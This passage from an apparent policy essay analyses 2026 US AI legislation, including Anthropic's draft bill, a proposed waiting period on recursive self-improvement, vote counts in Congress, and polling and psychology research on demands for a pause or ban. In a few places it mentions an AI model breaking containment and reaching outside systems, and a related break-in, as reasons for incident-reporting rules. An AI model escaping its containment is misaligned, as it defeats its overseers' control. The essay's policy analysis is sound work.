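The draft would also stop states from suspending a model to prevent a catastrophe. According to Mowshowitz, eight states were suing OpenAI in October and asking judges to halt its testing of advanced models until it had adequate safeguards. Calvin read the provision as covering court orders as well as statutes, in which case it could take away the remedy those states wanted. He thought the bill would leave Americans less protected than existing law does, and said reading it had made him "viscerally angry".

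Bullock was kinder to the draft, calling it "pretty reasonable" and more than other leading developers had offered, in the reactions Mowshowitz collected. He liked its provisions for continuous auditors with more access to company information, but thought these might conflict with the constitutional limits on searches. Hashim also credited it with good security rules and some means of handling automated AI research. But both thought it weaker than FRONTIER overall. Bullock's main complaints were that it had almost no rulemaking and only a weak emergency power, and he thought a bill written after the summer's incidents should go further than one written before them.

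### Why a worried company would write it

Bullock suggested that both weaknesses had a respectable motive, since rulemaking and emergency orders are the easiest powers for a president to abuse against a company he dislikes. Anthropic had reason to expect such abuse. It had quarrelled with the Pentagon over how the military used its models, and the June export controls had forced it to withdraw its Fable model, an episode LawAI called a de facto licensing regime. The journalist Kelsey Piper concluded that Anthropic feared an executive branch that could stop it at will more than anything else in AI policy.

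Fear of abuse explains the role for judges reasonably well, but not the self-certified evaluators, because a company that distrusts the Commerce Department could ask for licensing by an independent board. A bill can also let the secretary act first and still limit abuse, as FRONTIER does by requiring written reasons, a hearing and an expiry date. FRONTIER would also stop the president from restricting a model by other means on the ground of imminent catastrophe. This would protect companies from improvised orders like the one in June, though an official could try to get round it by giving a different reason.

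Anthony Cimino, who runs Anthropic's federal affairs team, replied over the weekend in a message quoted by Mowshowitz. Cimino said that congressional offices had wanted to know what the June framework would look like as a bill, and that the draft covered some of the framework but not everything Anthropic hoped to see in law. He wrote that preemption should be "scalpel-like" and that the company would revise that part to make clear that states could still set standards for evaluators and regulate a company's ability to shut down a model. He defended a meaningful standard for courts but agreed that the bar couldn't be so high that nobody ever used the power.

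Cimino had a fair answer on two points to the charge that the draft ignored the summer's events. The draft would let a court halt a company's internal use of a model, and it would require companies to report a model that broke containment and reached outside systems. The reporting requirement fits the Hugging Face attack, which California's definition of an incident may not cover.

His comparison with workplace safety law was less successful. He wanted courts to act as quickly on AI as they do on dangerous workplaces, but Mowshowitz pointed out that judges in workplace cases can issue a temporary order without notifying the employer. Mowshowitz thought AI needed at least that, because some mistakes with it would be permanent.

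### A low opening position

Critics objected to the timing as much as to the terms. Mowshowitz argued that a group circulating a bill is showing what it will ask for, not its ideal law, so everyone will expect it to settle for less. He was criticizing a moderate demand with the anchoring argument that people use to defend maximal ones. Alex Bores, the New York legislator who sponsored the RAISE Act, asked how anyone could watch the events of the summer and still offer a bill written to fit the June framework. He also quoted the framework against the draft, since the framework had said Congress should preempt state law only with rules at least as strong as the framework's own strongest proposals.

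The FRONTIER Act was already under consideration, which limits how far a weaker draft could lower expectations. Anthropic's reputation is a better reason to think the draft mattered. When the company best known for warning about AI proposes a court order, a senator who wants to weaken FRONTIER can say that even Anthropic considers it too strict. Cimino defended the draft by saying that some members of Congress would support a safety bill only if it constrained other regulation. That is true, but the draft constrained the states more than FRONTIER did and gave less in return.

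Hashim feared that Anthropic's draft would "slam" the policy window shut. His reason was that New York's new office can tighten its reporting rules without another vote by legislators. The draft would have overridden those rules without letting the Commerce Department set standards for evaluators or decide what counts as safe, so only Congress could have strengthened the law. This limit was built into the draft and would have applied even if the law had reassured nobody.

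Mowshowitz wanted advocates to refuse any such bargain and wait for the new Congress. He noted that Meta had taken back $25 million of the $65 million it had put into its midterm campaign on AI, and expected the industry's position to keep weakening. He feared that Republicans would pass preemption before they lost their majorities, but they held only 53 Senate seats in October and would have needed at least seven Democrats to end a filibuster. Waiting changes who controls the committees, but the president keeps the veto, so waiting is more useful for avoiding a bad federal law than for getting a good one.

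### From the July letter to a waiting period

The other half of Anthropic's position came from an argument about the speed of AI development. In July, more than 1,300 employees of AI companies signed a letter asking the US government to support work with other countries on the methods and institutions needed to "deliberately pace the frontier" of automated AI development. They did not ask anyone to slow down yet. Lifland and colleagues take pacing to mean controlling when companies develop AI above a given level of ability, either in one country or, as the letter proposed, internationally. Asking for the means to slow down is moderate by the usual test, though an obvious use of those means is a pause.

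Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier* on 12 September. The news agency ANI reported that he proposed outside evaluators working inside the companies, coordination among companies on the speed of progress, and global cooperation. Anthropic committed to the outside evaluators without waiting for its competitors, and Sam Altman of OpenAI promised to match the commitment. Trump asked when the leaders of an industry had ever called for regulation that would drive them into "oblivion and bankruptcy".

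The sequel of 30 November turned the essay into five principles for legislation. According to the summary in Hot Air's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei* (2026), companies would assess risks before training a frontier model or using it internally, and disclose serious incidents publicly. Government agencies, or organisations they licensed, would test the models. The government could use a defined administrative process to block training, internal use or release if the risk was unacceptable. Evaluators inside each company would have the same access as employees. Companies would have to meet safety thresholds before advancing, and Congress would set a speed limit on recursive self-improvement.

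The outline reversed nearly every point that critics had attacked in October. It called for licensed testers, a government agency instead of a judge, and a standard of unacceptable risk instead of imminent catastrophe. Common Dreams quotes Amodei's promise to campaign for these measures with states "largely free to adopt stronger protections". The two texts were only 45 days apart. Both the backlash and the Democrats' midterm victory came in between, and either could have made the stronger position more attractive. To test whether the company meant it, Bullock proposed that somebody write the bill the essay describes and that Anthropic say publicly whether it supports it.

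The most original part is the speed limit, which would make a company wait 60 to 90 days after finishing a model that advanced the frontier before using it to help build the next one. An agency could extend the wait. InfoCom reports that Amodei compared this to the control rod that keeps a nuclear reactor from getting out of control. Anthropic has adopted a 14-day version that exempts safety research, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026).

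How much the wait slows a company depends on how much better the new model is at research. Suppose that building a successor takes 180 days with the old model's help. In one case the new model would cut that to 90 days, and in the other to 18. During the wait, the company keeps working at the old speed, so a 60-day wait gets a third of the work done before the new model can help with the rest. (These figures are invented, and they ignore the time that a training run takes on even the fastest chips.)

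| Waiting period | Days to build the successor if the new model doubles research speed | Days if it makes research ten times faster |
|---|---|---|
| None | 90 | 18 |
| 14 days | 97 | 31 |
| 60 days | 120 | 72 |
| 90 days | 135 | 99 |

The wait causes little delay when the new model is a modest improvement and a long delay when it is a huge one, as it should. But in both cases, even with a 90-day wait, the next model is ready in much less than the 180 days it would have taken without the new model. Once the old model can build a successor within the waiting period, the wait no longer delays the next model much. Legislators would then have to rely on the agency's power to extend the wait.

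The exemption for safety research could also become a loophole. Making a model follow instructions reliably tends to make it more useful, so a company could classify a good deal of ordinary development as safety research.

Amodei continued to reject a pause because he believes that authoritarian states must not develop powerful AI first, that its benefits are great, and that it can be built safely. He added that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that AI could not be built safely. That is a conditional pause in which the company judges whether the condition is met, much like the pledge it dropped in February. His concern about authoritarian states also counts against his own proposal to some extent. Freedom Bunker reports that he thinks American companies are rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese ones. In the first case above, a 90-day wait adds 45 days to each generation,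 so four generations would use up a six-month lead unless Chinese developers also slowed down.

### Replies from both directions

On the day the outline appeared, Casar responded that "blog posts are nice" but laws are better, and that Congress should ban AI too powerful for humans to control. Andrew Yoon, who heads research at the safety non-profit CivAI, thought the waiting periods were too short. He said that Amodei opposed full recursive self-improvement, but that Amodei's rules would let companies get dangerously close to it and would not stop progress from accelerating dramatically. The figures above support his point about acceleration. Westover and Sheffield objected to the whole approach of judging models one at a time.

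Other critics thought the outline gave the government too much power. Brivael Le Pogam, who co-founded an AI video startup, complained that Amodei had written pages about aligning AI but nothing about aligning the officials who would control it. Freedom Bunker, which quotes him, is a partisan site that mostly republishes other people's work, but his concern is serious, and Anthropic itself had acted on it in October. Le Pogam also expected that rules for companies with large legal teams would end up being written by those companies.

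Hot Air, a conservative site, went further, claiming that the regulation would depend on institutions controlled by Anthropic, its investors and its friends in effective altruism. The claim mistakes shared funders and personal ties for control. But many of the people qualified to evaluate frontier models do come from a small community that has received money from the same sources, so a strict test of independence would rule out some of the best evaluators. The charge is a strong argument against letting evaluators certify themselves, but a weaker one against FRONTIER, which would have officials examine the funding and leadership of verifiers and congressional auditors report annually on the industry's influence over them.

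Both sets of critics doubt that case-by-case approval will restrain the companies fairly. Casar and Yoon expect officials to be too lenient, and Le Pogam expects them to be arbitrary or captured. A fixed rule, such as a cap on computing power for automated research, would partly address both concerns, though Le Pogam would presumably object to the cap too.

### Sixty votes, a veto and the next shock

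The midterms changed the arithmetic less than the scale of the victory suggests. Rob Wiblin, who hosts the podcast of the careers advice charity 80,000 Hours, puts the Democrats at 56 seats in the Senate and at least 250 in the House from January. If every Democrat votes for a bill, it needs this many Republicans:

| Hurdle | Votes needed | Democratic seats | Republicans needed |
|---|---|---|---|
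| Ending a Senate filibuster | 60 | 56 | 4 of 44 |
| Overriding a veto in the Senate | 67 | 56 | 11 of 44 |
| Overriding a veto in the House | 290 | 250 | 40 of 185 |

It is easy to imagine four Republican senators voting for a strict bill, since Josh Hawley and John Kennedy have already pushed for action on AI. A quarter of the party's senators and more than a fifth of its House members are much less likely to vote against their own president. Not every Democrat will vote for a strict bill either, and supporters will need another Republican for each one who refuses. The pivotal vote on any bill that Trump opposes therefore belongs to someone like the eleventh most willing Republican senator, who probably cares more about China and the cost to business than the average voter does.

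Wiblin proposes making two kinds of request at once. He thinks Congress should pass measures that are already popular, such as rules to protect model weights from theft and tighter controls on chip exports. He thinks some of these could win 70 to 90 Senate votes, enough to override a veto in that chamber. He is less sure about whistleblower protection, incident reporting and emergency shutdown powers. Money for the government's AI testing centre could go into must-pass bills, which are hard for a president to veto, and senators could question Trump's nominees for jobs that involve AI.

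He also wants committees to question company staff under oath about matters such as what they are training, how much computing power they use and whether they have left embarrassing safety tests unpublished. Hearings need neither the president's signature nor 60 Senate votes, so they are the part of his plan that the new majority can most easily carry out. The testimony would also give legislators facts they lacked in 2023, when Blumenthal mistook a warning about extinction for one about jobs.

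Wiblin doesn't think these measures would be enough. He wants companies to slow down while their models are around human level, and guesses that only another event at least as shocking as the Hugging Face break-in and Coxon's resignation would produce the votes for that. So he wants people to draft much stronger laws now, while they have time to think.

Opponents of state regulation tried to attach preemption to the defence bill in 2025 and could try again, a risk of the must-pass route that he doesn't discuss. A popular measure like incident reporting is also a natural thing to offer in exchange for preemption, as in both FRONTIER and Anthropic's draft. Advocates who pass such measures without preemption lose little if a shock comes later, but if they accept preemption, the states can't respond to the shock while Congress argues.

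The FRONTIER Act is an early test of whether having a draft ready is enough. Its sponsors had published most of the text before the break-in and introduced the bill while the story was still in the news. By the middle of September, the bill had not received a hearing, and the House was about to leave for the election. Good drafting didn't help with the calendar, the committees or a president who thought the whole thing was a hoax. A worse incident might remove those obstacles, but advocates would also need a committee chair who had agreed in advance to move the bill.

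Wiblin expects a frightened public to want something simple, and guesses that the slogan will be "ban superintelligence". Legislators who had never followed the subject might then sponsor the next law, using whatever text matched the slogan. The main such text in Congress is Sanders and Casar's bill, which has a loose definition and would ban fine-tuning models that people have already downloaded. Moderates who would prefer no ban therefore have a reason to help draft a better ban.

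## Polls on strong AI measures and what lawmakers believe voters want

Wiblin's slogan is a guess about what voters will want after another shock. Many campaigners believe that voters already want stronger measures than politicians assume. That belief contains three claims: voters support strong measures, politicians underestimate that support, and the support would change how people vote. Pollsters have tested the first claim many times since 2023, but there is much less evidence for the other two.

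### Is AI moving too fast?

Pollsters who don't campaign on AI agree that most Americans think it is moving too fast. In February 2026, the Pew Research Center asked 5,119 adults whether AI was advancing too quickly, too slowly or at about the right pace, and 63% chose "too quickly" (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026, *Americans and AI 2026*). The AP-NORC Center, a partnership between the Associated Press and a research institute at the University of Chicago, put a similar question to 2,140 adults in late September, and the figure was 64% (Labow, 2026, *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*). Between those two polls, YouGov (2026) asked the question at least three times in its polls for *The Economist*.

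| Poll | Dates in 2026 | Too fast | About right | Too slow | Unsure or no answer | Too fast, among people with a view |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gottfried and colleagues (Pew) | 17–23 February | 63% | 19% | 2% | 16% | 75% |
| YouGov | 9–11 May | 71% | 27% | 2% | 0% | 71% |
| YouGov | 29 May–1 June | 65% | 22% | 1% | 12% | 74% |
| YouGov | 25–27 July | 63% | 24% | 2% | 11% | 71% |
| Labow (AP-NORC) | 24–28 September | 64% | 27% | 8% | 1% | 65% |

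YouGov's first poll apparently gave people no way to say they were unsure, since the shares for its three answers add up to 100%. In its poll three weeks later, 12% gave none of the three answers. The "too fast" share was six points lower overall but slightly higher among people with a view. Almost everyone in the AP-NORC poll also picked one of the three answers. Unsure people may choose "about right" when they have to pick an answer, which would explain why it got 27% in both polls.

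The figures barely changed over the summer, despite the Hugging Face break-in and Coxon's resignation. People who already thought AI was moving too fast could have become much more worried without changing their answer, so the question is a poor measure of how events affected the public. The stable figures do rule out a large shift among people who had been content.

Opinion has changed more since 2023, but the direction of the change depends on which 2023 poll is the baseline. *AI policy insights from the AIMS survey* reports that 49% thought AI development was "too fast" that year, while 30% were content with the pace and 19% were uncertain. It also cites a 2023 poll from the AI Policy Institute, a think tank that campaigns for regulation, in which 72% preferred to slow AI down. Public worry appears to have risen by 14 points since the first poll or fallen by nine since the second.

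People can say that AI is moving too fast without wanting the government to do anything in particular. In the AP-NORC poll, about eight in ten adults said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, and about as many said this about protecting workers. Slightly fewer than half said it about competing with China. Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026) quotes a truck driver from Minnesota whose biggest concern was losing his job to self-driving trucks, though he also mentioned the film *Terminator*. A poll that counts him as worried doesn't show whether he would prefer a ban on superintelligence or a law about trucks.

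The news organisation Politico commissioned a poll on something closer to a maximal demand. The Blaze's *Poll* (2026) reports that the research firm Public First surveyed 2,064 adults for Politico between 13 and 15 September. Of these, 48% wanted to pause AI development to reduce the risks, 31% wanted development to continue, and 22% didn't know. In the same poll, 63% saw at least a moderate risk that AI would destroy humanity, so at least 15% saw such a risk but didn't back a pause.

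Among respondents the pollsters classed as on the right based on their 2024 vote, a pause led by only 44% to 40%. On the left, it led by 58% to 28%. Both groups had a smaller share of undecided people than the whole sample, so those who had voted for neither side must have been the most undecided.

### Where the quoted figures come from

Politicians and campaigners often repeat a percentage without the question that produced it. Wiblin says that 67% of Americans think AI is advancing too quickly and 2% too slowly, but he doesn't name a poll. Pew's February survey contains both numbers, but its 67% is the share with little or no confidence in the government's ability to regulate AI effectively. He may have confused two Pew results, or he may have used a later YouGov poll, since 67% is well within the range of that firm's results. Either way, the discrepancy wouldn't affect his argument, because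 the correct figure is at most a few points lower.

Wiblin also says that four in five Americans want the government to keep AI safety rules even if this slows development. That matches a 2025 Gallup result, which Demand Progress' *Instead of Listening to Americans* also cites. Gallup asked people to choose between keeping rules for AI safety and data security, even if that meant slower progress, and developing AI as quickly as possible, even if that meant fewer rules. This is strong evidence of support for moderate demands, but people who want a ban and people who want better protection for their personal data would also have chosen to keep the rules.

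Sanders's best-documented figure is 74%, the share of poll respondents who think the government isn't doing enough to regulate AI. He quoted it in a newspaper article, *AI Is a Threat to Everything the American People Hold Dear*, and TechRadar confirms that it comes from a Quinnipiac University poll. He has also quoted figures of 91% and 73%. A 2025 Future of Life Institute poll found that 73% wanted strong regulation, but the match may be a coincidence. None of the polls described here produced the 91% figure.

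Sanders used different figures in his December speech, saying that 81% of Americans believe Congress is not doing enough to regulate AI and that 70% oppose data centres in their communities, according to The New Republic's *Bernie Sanders Declares AI to Be a “National Emergency”*. Giella attributes the 70% to Gallup. BeInCrypto's *97% of Americans Want AI Regulated* quotes him on another survey, in which 97% agreed that AI safety should be regulated. Almost everyone agrees with that statement, so agreeing with it doesn't show whether someone supports his bill or wants only a form for reporting accidents.

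### How campaigners' questions change the answer

Data for Progress, a progressive polling firm, asked likely voters about Sanders and Casar's bill. Common Dreams' *68% of US Voters Back Sanders/Casar Bill for AI Pause* reports that 68% of more than 1,300 respondents supported the bill and 25% opposed it. Support was 72% among Democrats and 63% among Republicans.

Data for Progress published its result on 9 September, less than a week before Politico found only 48% support for a pause. Between the two polls, Coxon resigned and Amodei published an essay on slowing down, which should have raised support. The "don't know" answers explain part of the gap. Only 7% took no side in the Data for Progress poll, compared with 22% in Politico's. Among people who took a side, support was 73% in the Data for Progress poll and 61% in Politico's, which reduces the gap from 20 points to 12.

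The remaining 12 points probably reflect the samples and the questions. Likely voters differ from adults in general, and Data for Progress combined a temporary pause with a permanent ban on superintelligence, so its result doesn't show which half people supported. A pause that ends when the government has written safety rules also sounds like a way to get those rules. The difference between the polls matters most to Republican senators. A senator who saw the first poll would think a pause was popular with Republican voters, while one who saw the second would think they were almost evenly split.

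The Future of Life Institute commissioned a survey of 2,000 adults shortly before it published the 2025 call to prohibit superintelligence. In *The U.S. Public Wants Regulation (or Prohibition) of Expert‑Level and Superhuman AI* (Future of Life Institute, 2025), 64% supported a halt. The institute's analysis grouped people who thought such AI should never be developed with people who would allow it once it was confirmed to be controllable and safe, and labeled both "not bought in". The second group might be satisfied with a good testing law. Their condition could amount to a ban, as could Russell's request for proof of safety, but few respondents are likely to have thought about that.

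Pollsters can also make an option hard to choose by including something few people like, such as mistakes. Axios' *Americans to business* (2025) reported that 77% wanted companies to develop AI slowly and get it right the first time, even if that delayed breakthroughs, while 23% wanted them to develop it quickly and accept mistakes. An investor could get a very different result by asking whether the United States should slow down while China catches up.

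Mentioning a drawback usually reduces support. In a poll for Demand Progress, a campaign group that opposes the power of large technology companies, 79% wanted companies to prove their systems were safe before releasing them, but only 57% wanted more government oversight even if it meant slower progress. The two questions differ in other ways, so the mention of slower progress may not explain the whole 22-point gap. Support for the industry's projects also falls when a drawback is mentioned. *Americans See More Risk Than Reward From Artificial Intelligence* (Draeger, 2026) cites a poll in which only 12% would support a data centre that added $50 a month to energy prices.

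Polls about a pause can't easily describe its downsides, because economists don't know how much income or how many medicines it would delay. Campaigners are therefore measuring support before the opposing campaign has started.

### Accepting a ban and preferring one

Pollsters can compare moderate and maximal demands fairly only by asking the same people about both. YouGov did this for ControlAI in January 2025, asking 2,344 Britons about several measures. It found that 82% supported mandatory testing and 60% supported a ban on smarter-than-human AI. These figures add up to 142%, so at least 42% of respondents must have supported both, and most supporters of the ban evidently didn't regard testing as an unacceptable compromise.

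That poll shows what people would accept but not what they would choose. The AI Policy Institute made people choose in June 2026. AI Policy Institute's *AI Safety Majority Report* (2026) gives the answers of 1,007 likely voters to three pairs of options:

| Options | Chose the first | Chose the second | Not sure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mandatory standards, or no regulation | 78% | 8% | 14% |
| Mandatory standards, or a ban on more powerful AI | 66% | 21% | 13% |
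| A ban on more powerful AI, or no regulation | 63% | 17% | 20% |

In this table, voters prefer a ban to the present situation by more than three to one, which campaigners for a ban can cite, and they prefer standards to a ban by about the same ratio, which moderates can cite. The margin of error, 4.2 points, is far too small to change either result.

Support for a ban fell from 63% to 21% when the alternative was standards rather than no regulation. These voters resemble the governor in the bargaining model, who will sign a stricter bill when there is no law than when he already has a mild one. The result supports the ceiling argument, and it is the best reason in any of these polls for a maximalist to worry about moderate laws. It also gives opponents of all regulation a reason to reconsider, since voters find a ban more appealing when the alternative is no regulation.

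The result depends on what voters think standards would achieve. According to the AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority*, the standards option would require companies to take measures to prevent AI from creating bioweapons or evading human control. Anyone who believed this had little reason to want a ban. A disclosure law like California's SB 53 would require much less. The institute didn't test a description of such a law, but if voters react as people did in Hagmann and his colleagues' climate experiments, an honest one would reduce support for a ban less than the standards option would.

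Voters who want officials to set standards might also expect them to do it badly, or doubt that anybody would enforce the standards. Pew found that 67% had little or no confidence in government regulation of AI, up from 62% in 2024, and that Democrats had become more sceptical than Republicans.

A middle course has broad support. The Fort Worth Star-Telegram's *How do Democrats, Republicans feel about AI?* reports that in another AI Policy Institute question, 68% of respondents, including 64% of Republicans, supported a "formal review process" for the most advanced models before wide release.

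### Do politicians misjudge their voters?

American politicians have misjudged public opinion on other subjects. In *Bias in Perceptions of Public Opinion among Political Elites*, David Broockman and Christopher Skovron (2018) surveyed 3,765 state-level politicians in 2012 and 2014. The politicians estimated how many of their constituents supported particular policies, and the researchers compared these estimates with polling data for the same districts. On nine issues, politicians from both parties greatly overestimated support for the conservative position, and Republicans made the larger errors. The researchers suspected that this was partly because Republican voters had been especially likely to contact their legislators.

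Alexander Hertel-Fernandez, Matto Mildenberger and Leah Stokes (2019) asked senior congressional staff a similar question in *Legislative Staff and Representation in Congress*. The staff also misjudged what constituents wanted, and they tended to assume that constituents agreed with them. Those who relied more on conservative and business groups for information were less accurate.

These findings could easily apply to AI. Companies have far more lobbyists than safety campaigners do, so a legislator who judges opinion by the people he meets would probably underestimate support for regulation. But an MP who received many emails through ControlAI's tool might overestimate how many voters had heard of superintelligence. The earlier studies also concerned familiar disputes between left and right, whereas AI divides the parties less. In the AP-NORC poll, 54% of Republicans and 76% of Democrats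 thought AI was developing too quickly.

Sophia Hatz, Noemi Dreksler and colleagues ran the best-known survey of officials about AI, polling American local officials in 2022 and 2023. Most supported government oversight of AI, and Republican officials moved to majority support between the two years. Many officials felt too poorly informed to make decisions about AI. The survey measured the officials' own opinions, not their guesses about voters, so it can't show whether officials underestimate public support. Researchers could test this directly with Broockman and Skovron's method, by asking legislators what share of their voters support audits, a pause and a ban, and comparing each guess with a poll in the district.

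Even then, the researcher would have to decide which poll was correct. A legislator who guessed that 25% of voters wanted a ban would be off by 38 points if the poll offered no regulation as the alternative, but by only four if it offered mandatory standards. Campaigners who say that politicians underestimate support for a ban usually assume the first comparison.

Votes in Congress suggest that politicians understand the demand for moderate rules fairly well. *Poll finds bipartisan agreement on a key issue*, a December 2025 article in the Cobb County Courier by researchers who had run their own poll, argued that lawmakers who wanted to permit AI regulation were in line with the public. It cited the Senate's 99–1 vote against a ban on state AI laws, which 17 Republican governors had also opposed. Congress has not voted on an AI pause or ban, so there is no similar evidence for those measures.

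Politicians may also know what voters want and refuse to do it for other reasons. In the AP-NORC poll, 31% approved of Trump's handling of AI and 67% disapproved, according to the Los Angeles Times. He almost certainly knows his position is unpopular, and he has defended it with arguments about China and economic growth. If he already accepts the polls, more polling wouldn't change his mind.

Campaigners who want to correct a misperception also need politicians to look at the evidence. In a New Mexico experiment, Daniel Butler and David Nickerson (2011) sent some state legislators poll results from their own districts before a vote on tax rebates. Those legislators were more likely to vote as their constituents wished. But when Joshua Kalla and Ethan Porter (2021) offered 2,346 legislators access to an online summary of their constituents' opinions, only 11% looked at it, and those who did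 were no better at estimating opinion afterwards. The two experiments suggest that campaigners should send legislators local poll results on bills they are about to vote on. National percentages in a press release are more like the summaries Kalla and Porter offered.

### Would anyone vote on it?

A politician can safely ignore a majority whose members vote on other issues. Wiblin thinks AI was not among the three biggest issues in the November 2026 midterms but may have been the fourth or fifth most important cause of the backlash against Republicans. He cites no exit poll for this ranking, so it is an informed observer's estimate. If he is right, AI mattered far more than in any earlier election but still less than the issues that decided most votes.

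Campaigners have weak evidence that AI policy affects how people vote. *AI Polling Memo* (2026), from Public Citizen, a consumer group that supports regulation, reports that 76% of voters would prefer a candidate in their district who supports regulating AI because of its risks. But real candidates also have a party and positions on prices, immigration and abortion. A voter who prefers the pro-regulation candidate when told nothing else may never choose one over her own party's candidate.

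AP-NORC's September poll is a reason to doubt that AI decided many races. Asked which party would handle AI better, 23% of respondents said the Democrats and 21% the Republicans, while 39% trusted neither. Voters who wanted strict control of AI had no obvious party to reward, particularly because Sanders, the best-known supporter of a ban, was only one member of a divided caucus. Democrats did very well in November, but the results don't show that voters gave them a mandate on AI.

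How strongly voters feel about a law can matter more than how many support it. In an invented example, 65% of voters want a strict law and 2% of them would change their vote over it, while 25% oppose the law and 6% of them would change theirs. A candidate who supports the law gains 1.3% of the electorate and loses 1.5%, so she is better off opposing a policy that most voters want. If the summer's events raised the supporters' share from 2% to 4%, she would gain 2.6% and still lose 1.5%, so she would be better off supporting it. Support could therefore hold steady in polls while its effect on elections changed greatly, and only questions about how people would vote could reveal the change. Pollsters could show people pairs of imaginary candidates whose positions on AI and other issues vary at random, then measure how often the AI position changes the choice.

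Voters passed most of the ballot measures restricting data centres, though counts differ. Giella reports that 46 of 47 passed in November, while Landes (2026), in *Congresswoman Calls for AI Superintelligence Ban*, reports about 33 of roughly 45. Trackers may disagree about which measures count as restrictive.

In a Gallup poll, 70% of Americans opposed a data centre in their area, nearly half of them strongly. The Annenberg Public Policy Center found 49% opposed, 21% in favour and 30% on neither side. Common Dreams' *Poll Shows 63% of Americans Fear AI Could End Humanity* (2026) cites an AP poll in which about 60% supported limits on new data centres.

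Landes reports that the voters' main concerns were utility bills, noise and strain on local infrastructure, so a town that rejects a data centre may not mind if the company builds it in the next county. But the AI Policy Institute found that 57% would ban a local data centre if the alternative was to build it with no AI-specific rules, which hints that some opposition concerns AI itself. Without a version of the question that leaves AI out, nobody can separate those people from the ones who dislike the noise.

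The measures may still affect AI policy because they make opposing the industry look politically safe. Legislators who have watched dozens of towns vote against data centres have seen that the companies' money doesn't always win. That lesson applies equally to an audit bill and a ban, and more readily to a bill about electricity prices.

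## Experiments on extreme requests and radical flanks

Polls can measure whether people prefer a ban or an audit when offered both at once, but advocates make their requests one after another, often through different groups. Levin and his critics disagree about how the first request changes the response to the second. Psychologists have studied that question since the 1960s, though rarely with legislators as subjects or legislation as the request.

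### The order of two requests

In 1975 Robert Cialdini and colleagues ran an experiment with 72 students at Arizona State University. They asked one group to take young offenders on a two-hour trip to the zoo, and 17% agreed. They asked a second group to volunteer at a juvenile detention centre for two years, and after those students refused, 50% agreed to the zoo trip. They described both favours to a third group and asked for either one, and 25% chose the zoo trip. Psychologists call making a large request first, then a smaller one after it is refused, the door-in-the-face technique.

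The 33-point gap had a margin of error of about 25 points because each group had only 24 students. Genschow, Westfal and colleagues repeated the experiment in Cologne with 410 people and got similar rates of agreement (*Does social psychology persist over half a century*). In SPSP's *Do social psychology findings persist over time*, Genschow recalls being astonished by how closely the results matched.

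Cialdini attributed this to reciprocity. When someone gives up a large request for a small one, the other person feels obliged to make a concession too. He tested this in a second experiment by having a different person make the small request. About 11% of students agreed, compared with 55% when the same person made both requests and 32% when students heard only the small one.

Daniel O'Keefe and Scott Hale (1998) combined the results of many experiments on the door-in-the-face technique and found that it worked best when the same person made both the large request and the smaller one that followed, with little delay between them. This matters for the AI dispute because the ban and the audits usually come from different people. A senator who turns down Sanders's ban has no obligation to support Obernolte's audits in return. The technique would apply more directly to a group like ControlAI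 if it asked for a ban, accepted a refusal and then asked for testing. A review by Thomas Feeley and colleagues (2012) found that the technique made people more likely to agree to the second request, but did not reliably make them more likely to do what they had agreed to.

Asking for something small first can work too. In 1966 Jonathan Freedman and Scott Fraser asked Californian housewives a few questions about soap by telephone. Three days later they asked whether a team of men could spend two hours listing everything in the women's cupboards. Of the women who had answered the questions, 53% agreed, compared with 22% of those who had heard only the second request. This is the closest experimental equivalent of the ratchet, and ControlAI did something similar when it collected signatures for regulation before asking for a ban. Both orders have raised compliance in experiments, so advocates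 can't tell from these results alone which request to make first.

### Opening high and walking away

Bargaining experiments give the maximalists better support. Dan Orr and Chris Guthrie (2006) combined studies of negotiation and found a correlation of about 0.5 between the opening figure and the final price. Roughly, each extra dollar in the opening offer went with another 50 cents in the settlement. The effect was smaller among negotiators with more experience or information, and a committee chair is more likely than a student to have both.

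Studies of final prices leave out negotiations that end without a deal. In *Starting High and Ending with Nothing*, Martin Schweinsberg and colleagues (2012) examined these failures and found that extreme first offers offended recipients and made them more likely to walk away, especially if they had little power.

An advocate has to weigh a better deal against a greater chance of no deal. Suppose a modest opening demand has an 80% chance of producing a law that scores 20 points for strictness, while an extreme one would produce a law that scores 30. The modest demand averages 16 points, so the extreme one is better only if its chance of success is above 53%. Nobody has measured how much an extreme opening demand lowers the chance of a law.

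Anchors can affect professionals too. Birte Englich, Thomas Mussweiler and Fritz Strack (2006) had German legal professionals roll loaded dice before choosing a sentence for an imaginary shoplifter. Those who rolled a high number chose about eight months on average, and those who rolled a low one chose about five. Anchoring could well influence the numbers in an AI bill, such as the size of a fine or the threshold for training compute. It may have less effect on a choice between a ban and an audit, because they are different kinds of rule. Policymakers may also compare a bill with having no law, as Newsom apparently did with SB 1047, rather than with a more extreme proposal.

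### Radical demands and radical tactics

Moderates and maximalists in the dispute over AI often belong to different groups, so research on radical flanks applies better than research on bargaining. The idea of a radical flank effect comes from Herbert Haines, who found in 1984 that moderate civil rights groups received more money from white donors as radical groups became prominent in the 1960s. Historical evidence alone can't show that the radicals caused the increase, because radicals may also become more extreme when moderates are already winning support.

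In *Radical flanks of social movements can increase support for moderate factions*, Simpson, Willer and Feinberg (2022) tested the effect in two online experiments, with 1,116 and 1,656 Americans. Participants read about one campaign group, then a second, moderate group whose description never changed. The researchers varied the first group's agenda and tactics separately. In the animal rights experiment, the group wanted either better conditions on farms or an end to all use of animals for food. It either held peaceful demonstrations or blocked traffic, threw blood on delivery trucks and sometimes advocated violence. In the climate experiment, the group wanted either to phase out certain uses of fossil fuels over 15 years or to end all use within one year. Its activists either marched peacefully or damaged property and threw stones at employees' cars.

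| First group's tactics | First group's agenda | Support for the moderate animal rights group (7-point scale) | Support for the moderate climate group (100-point scale) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Peaceful | Moderate | 4.90 | 68.4 |
| Peaceful | Radical | 5.12 | 70.2 |
| Destructive | Moderate | 5.32 | 73.5 |
| Destructive | Radical | 5.17 | 72.8 |

On average, destructive tactics raised support for the moderate group by 0.24 points in the first experiment and 3.8 in the second. Both effects are small, about 0.14 of a standard deviation (a measure of how much people's answers vary). A radical agenda had no clear effect on support, with p-values of 0.72 and 0.71, meaning that if agendas had no effect, differences at least this large would appear about 70% of the time.

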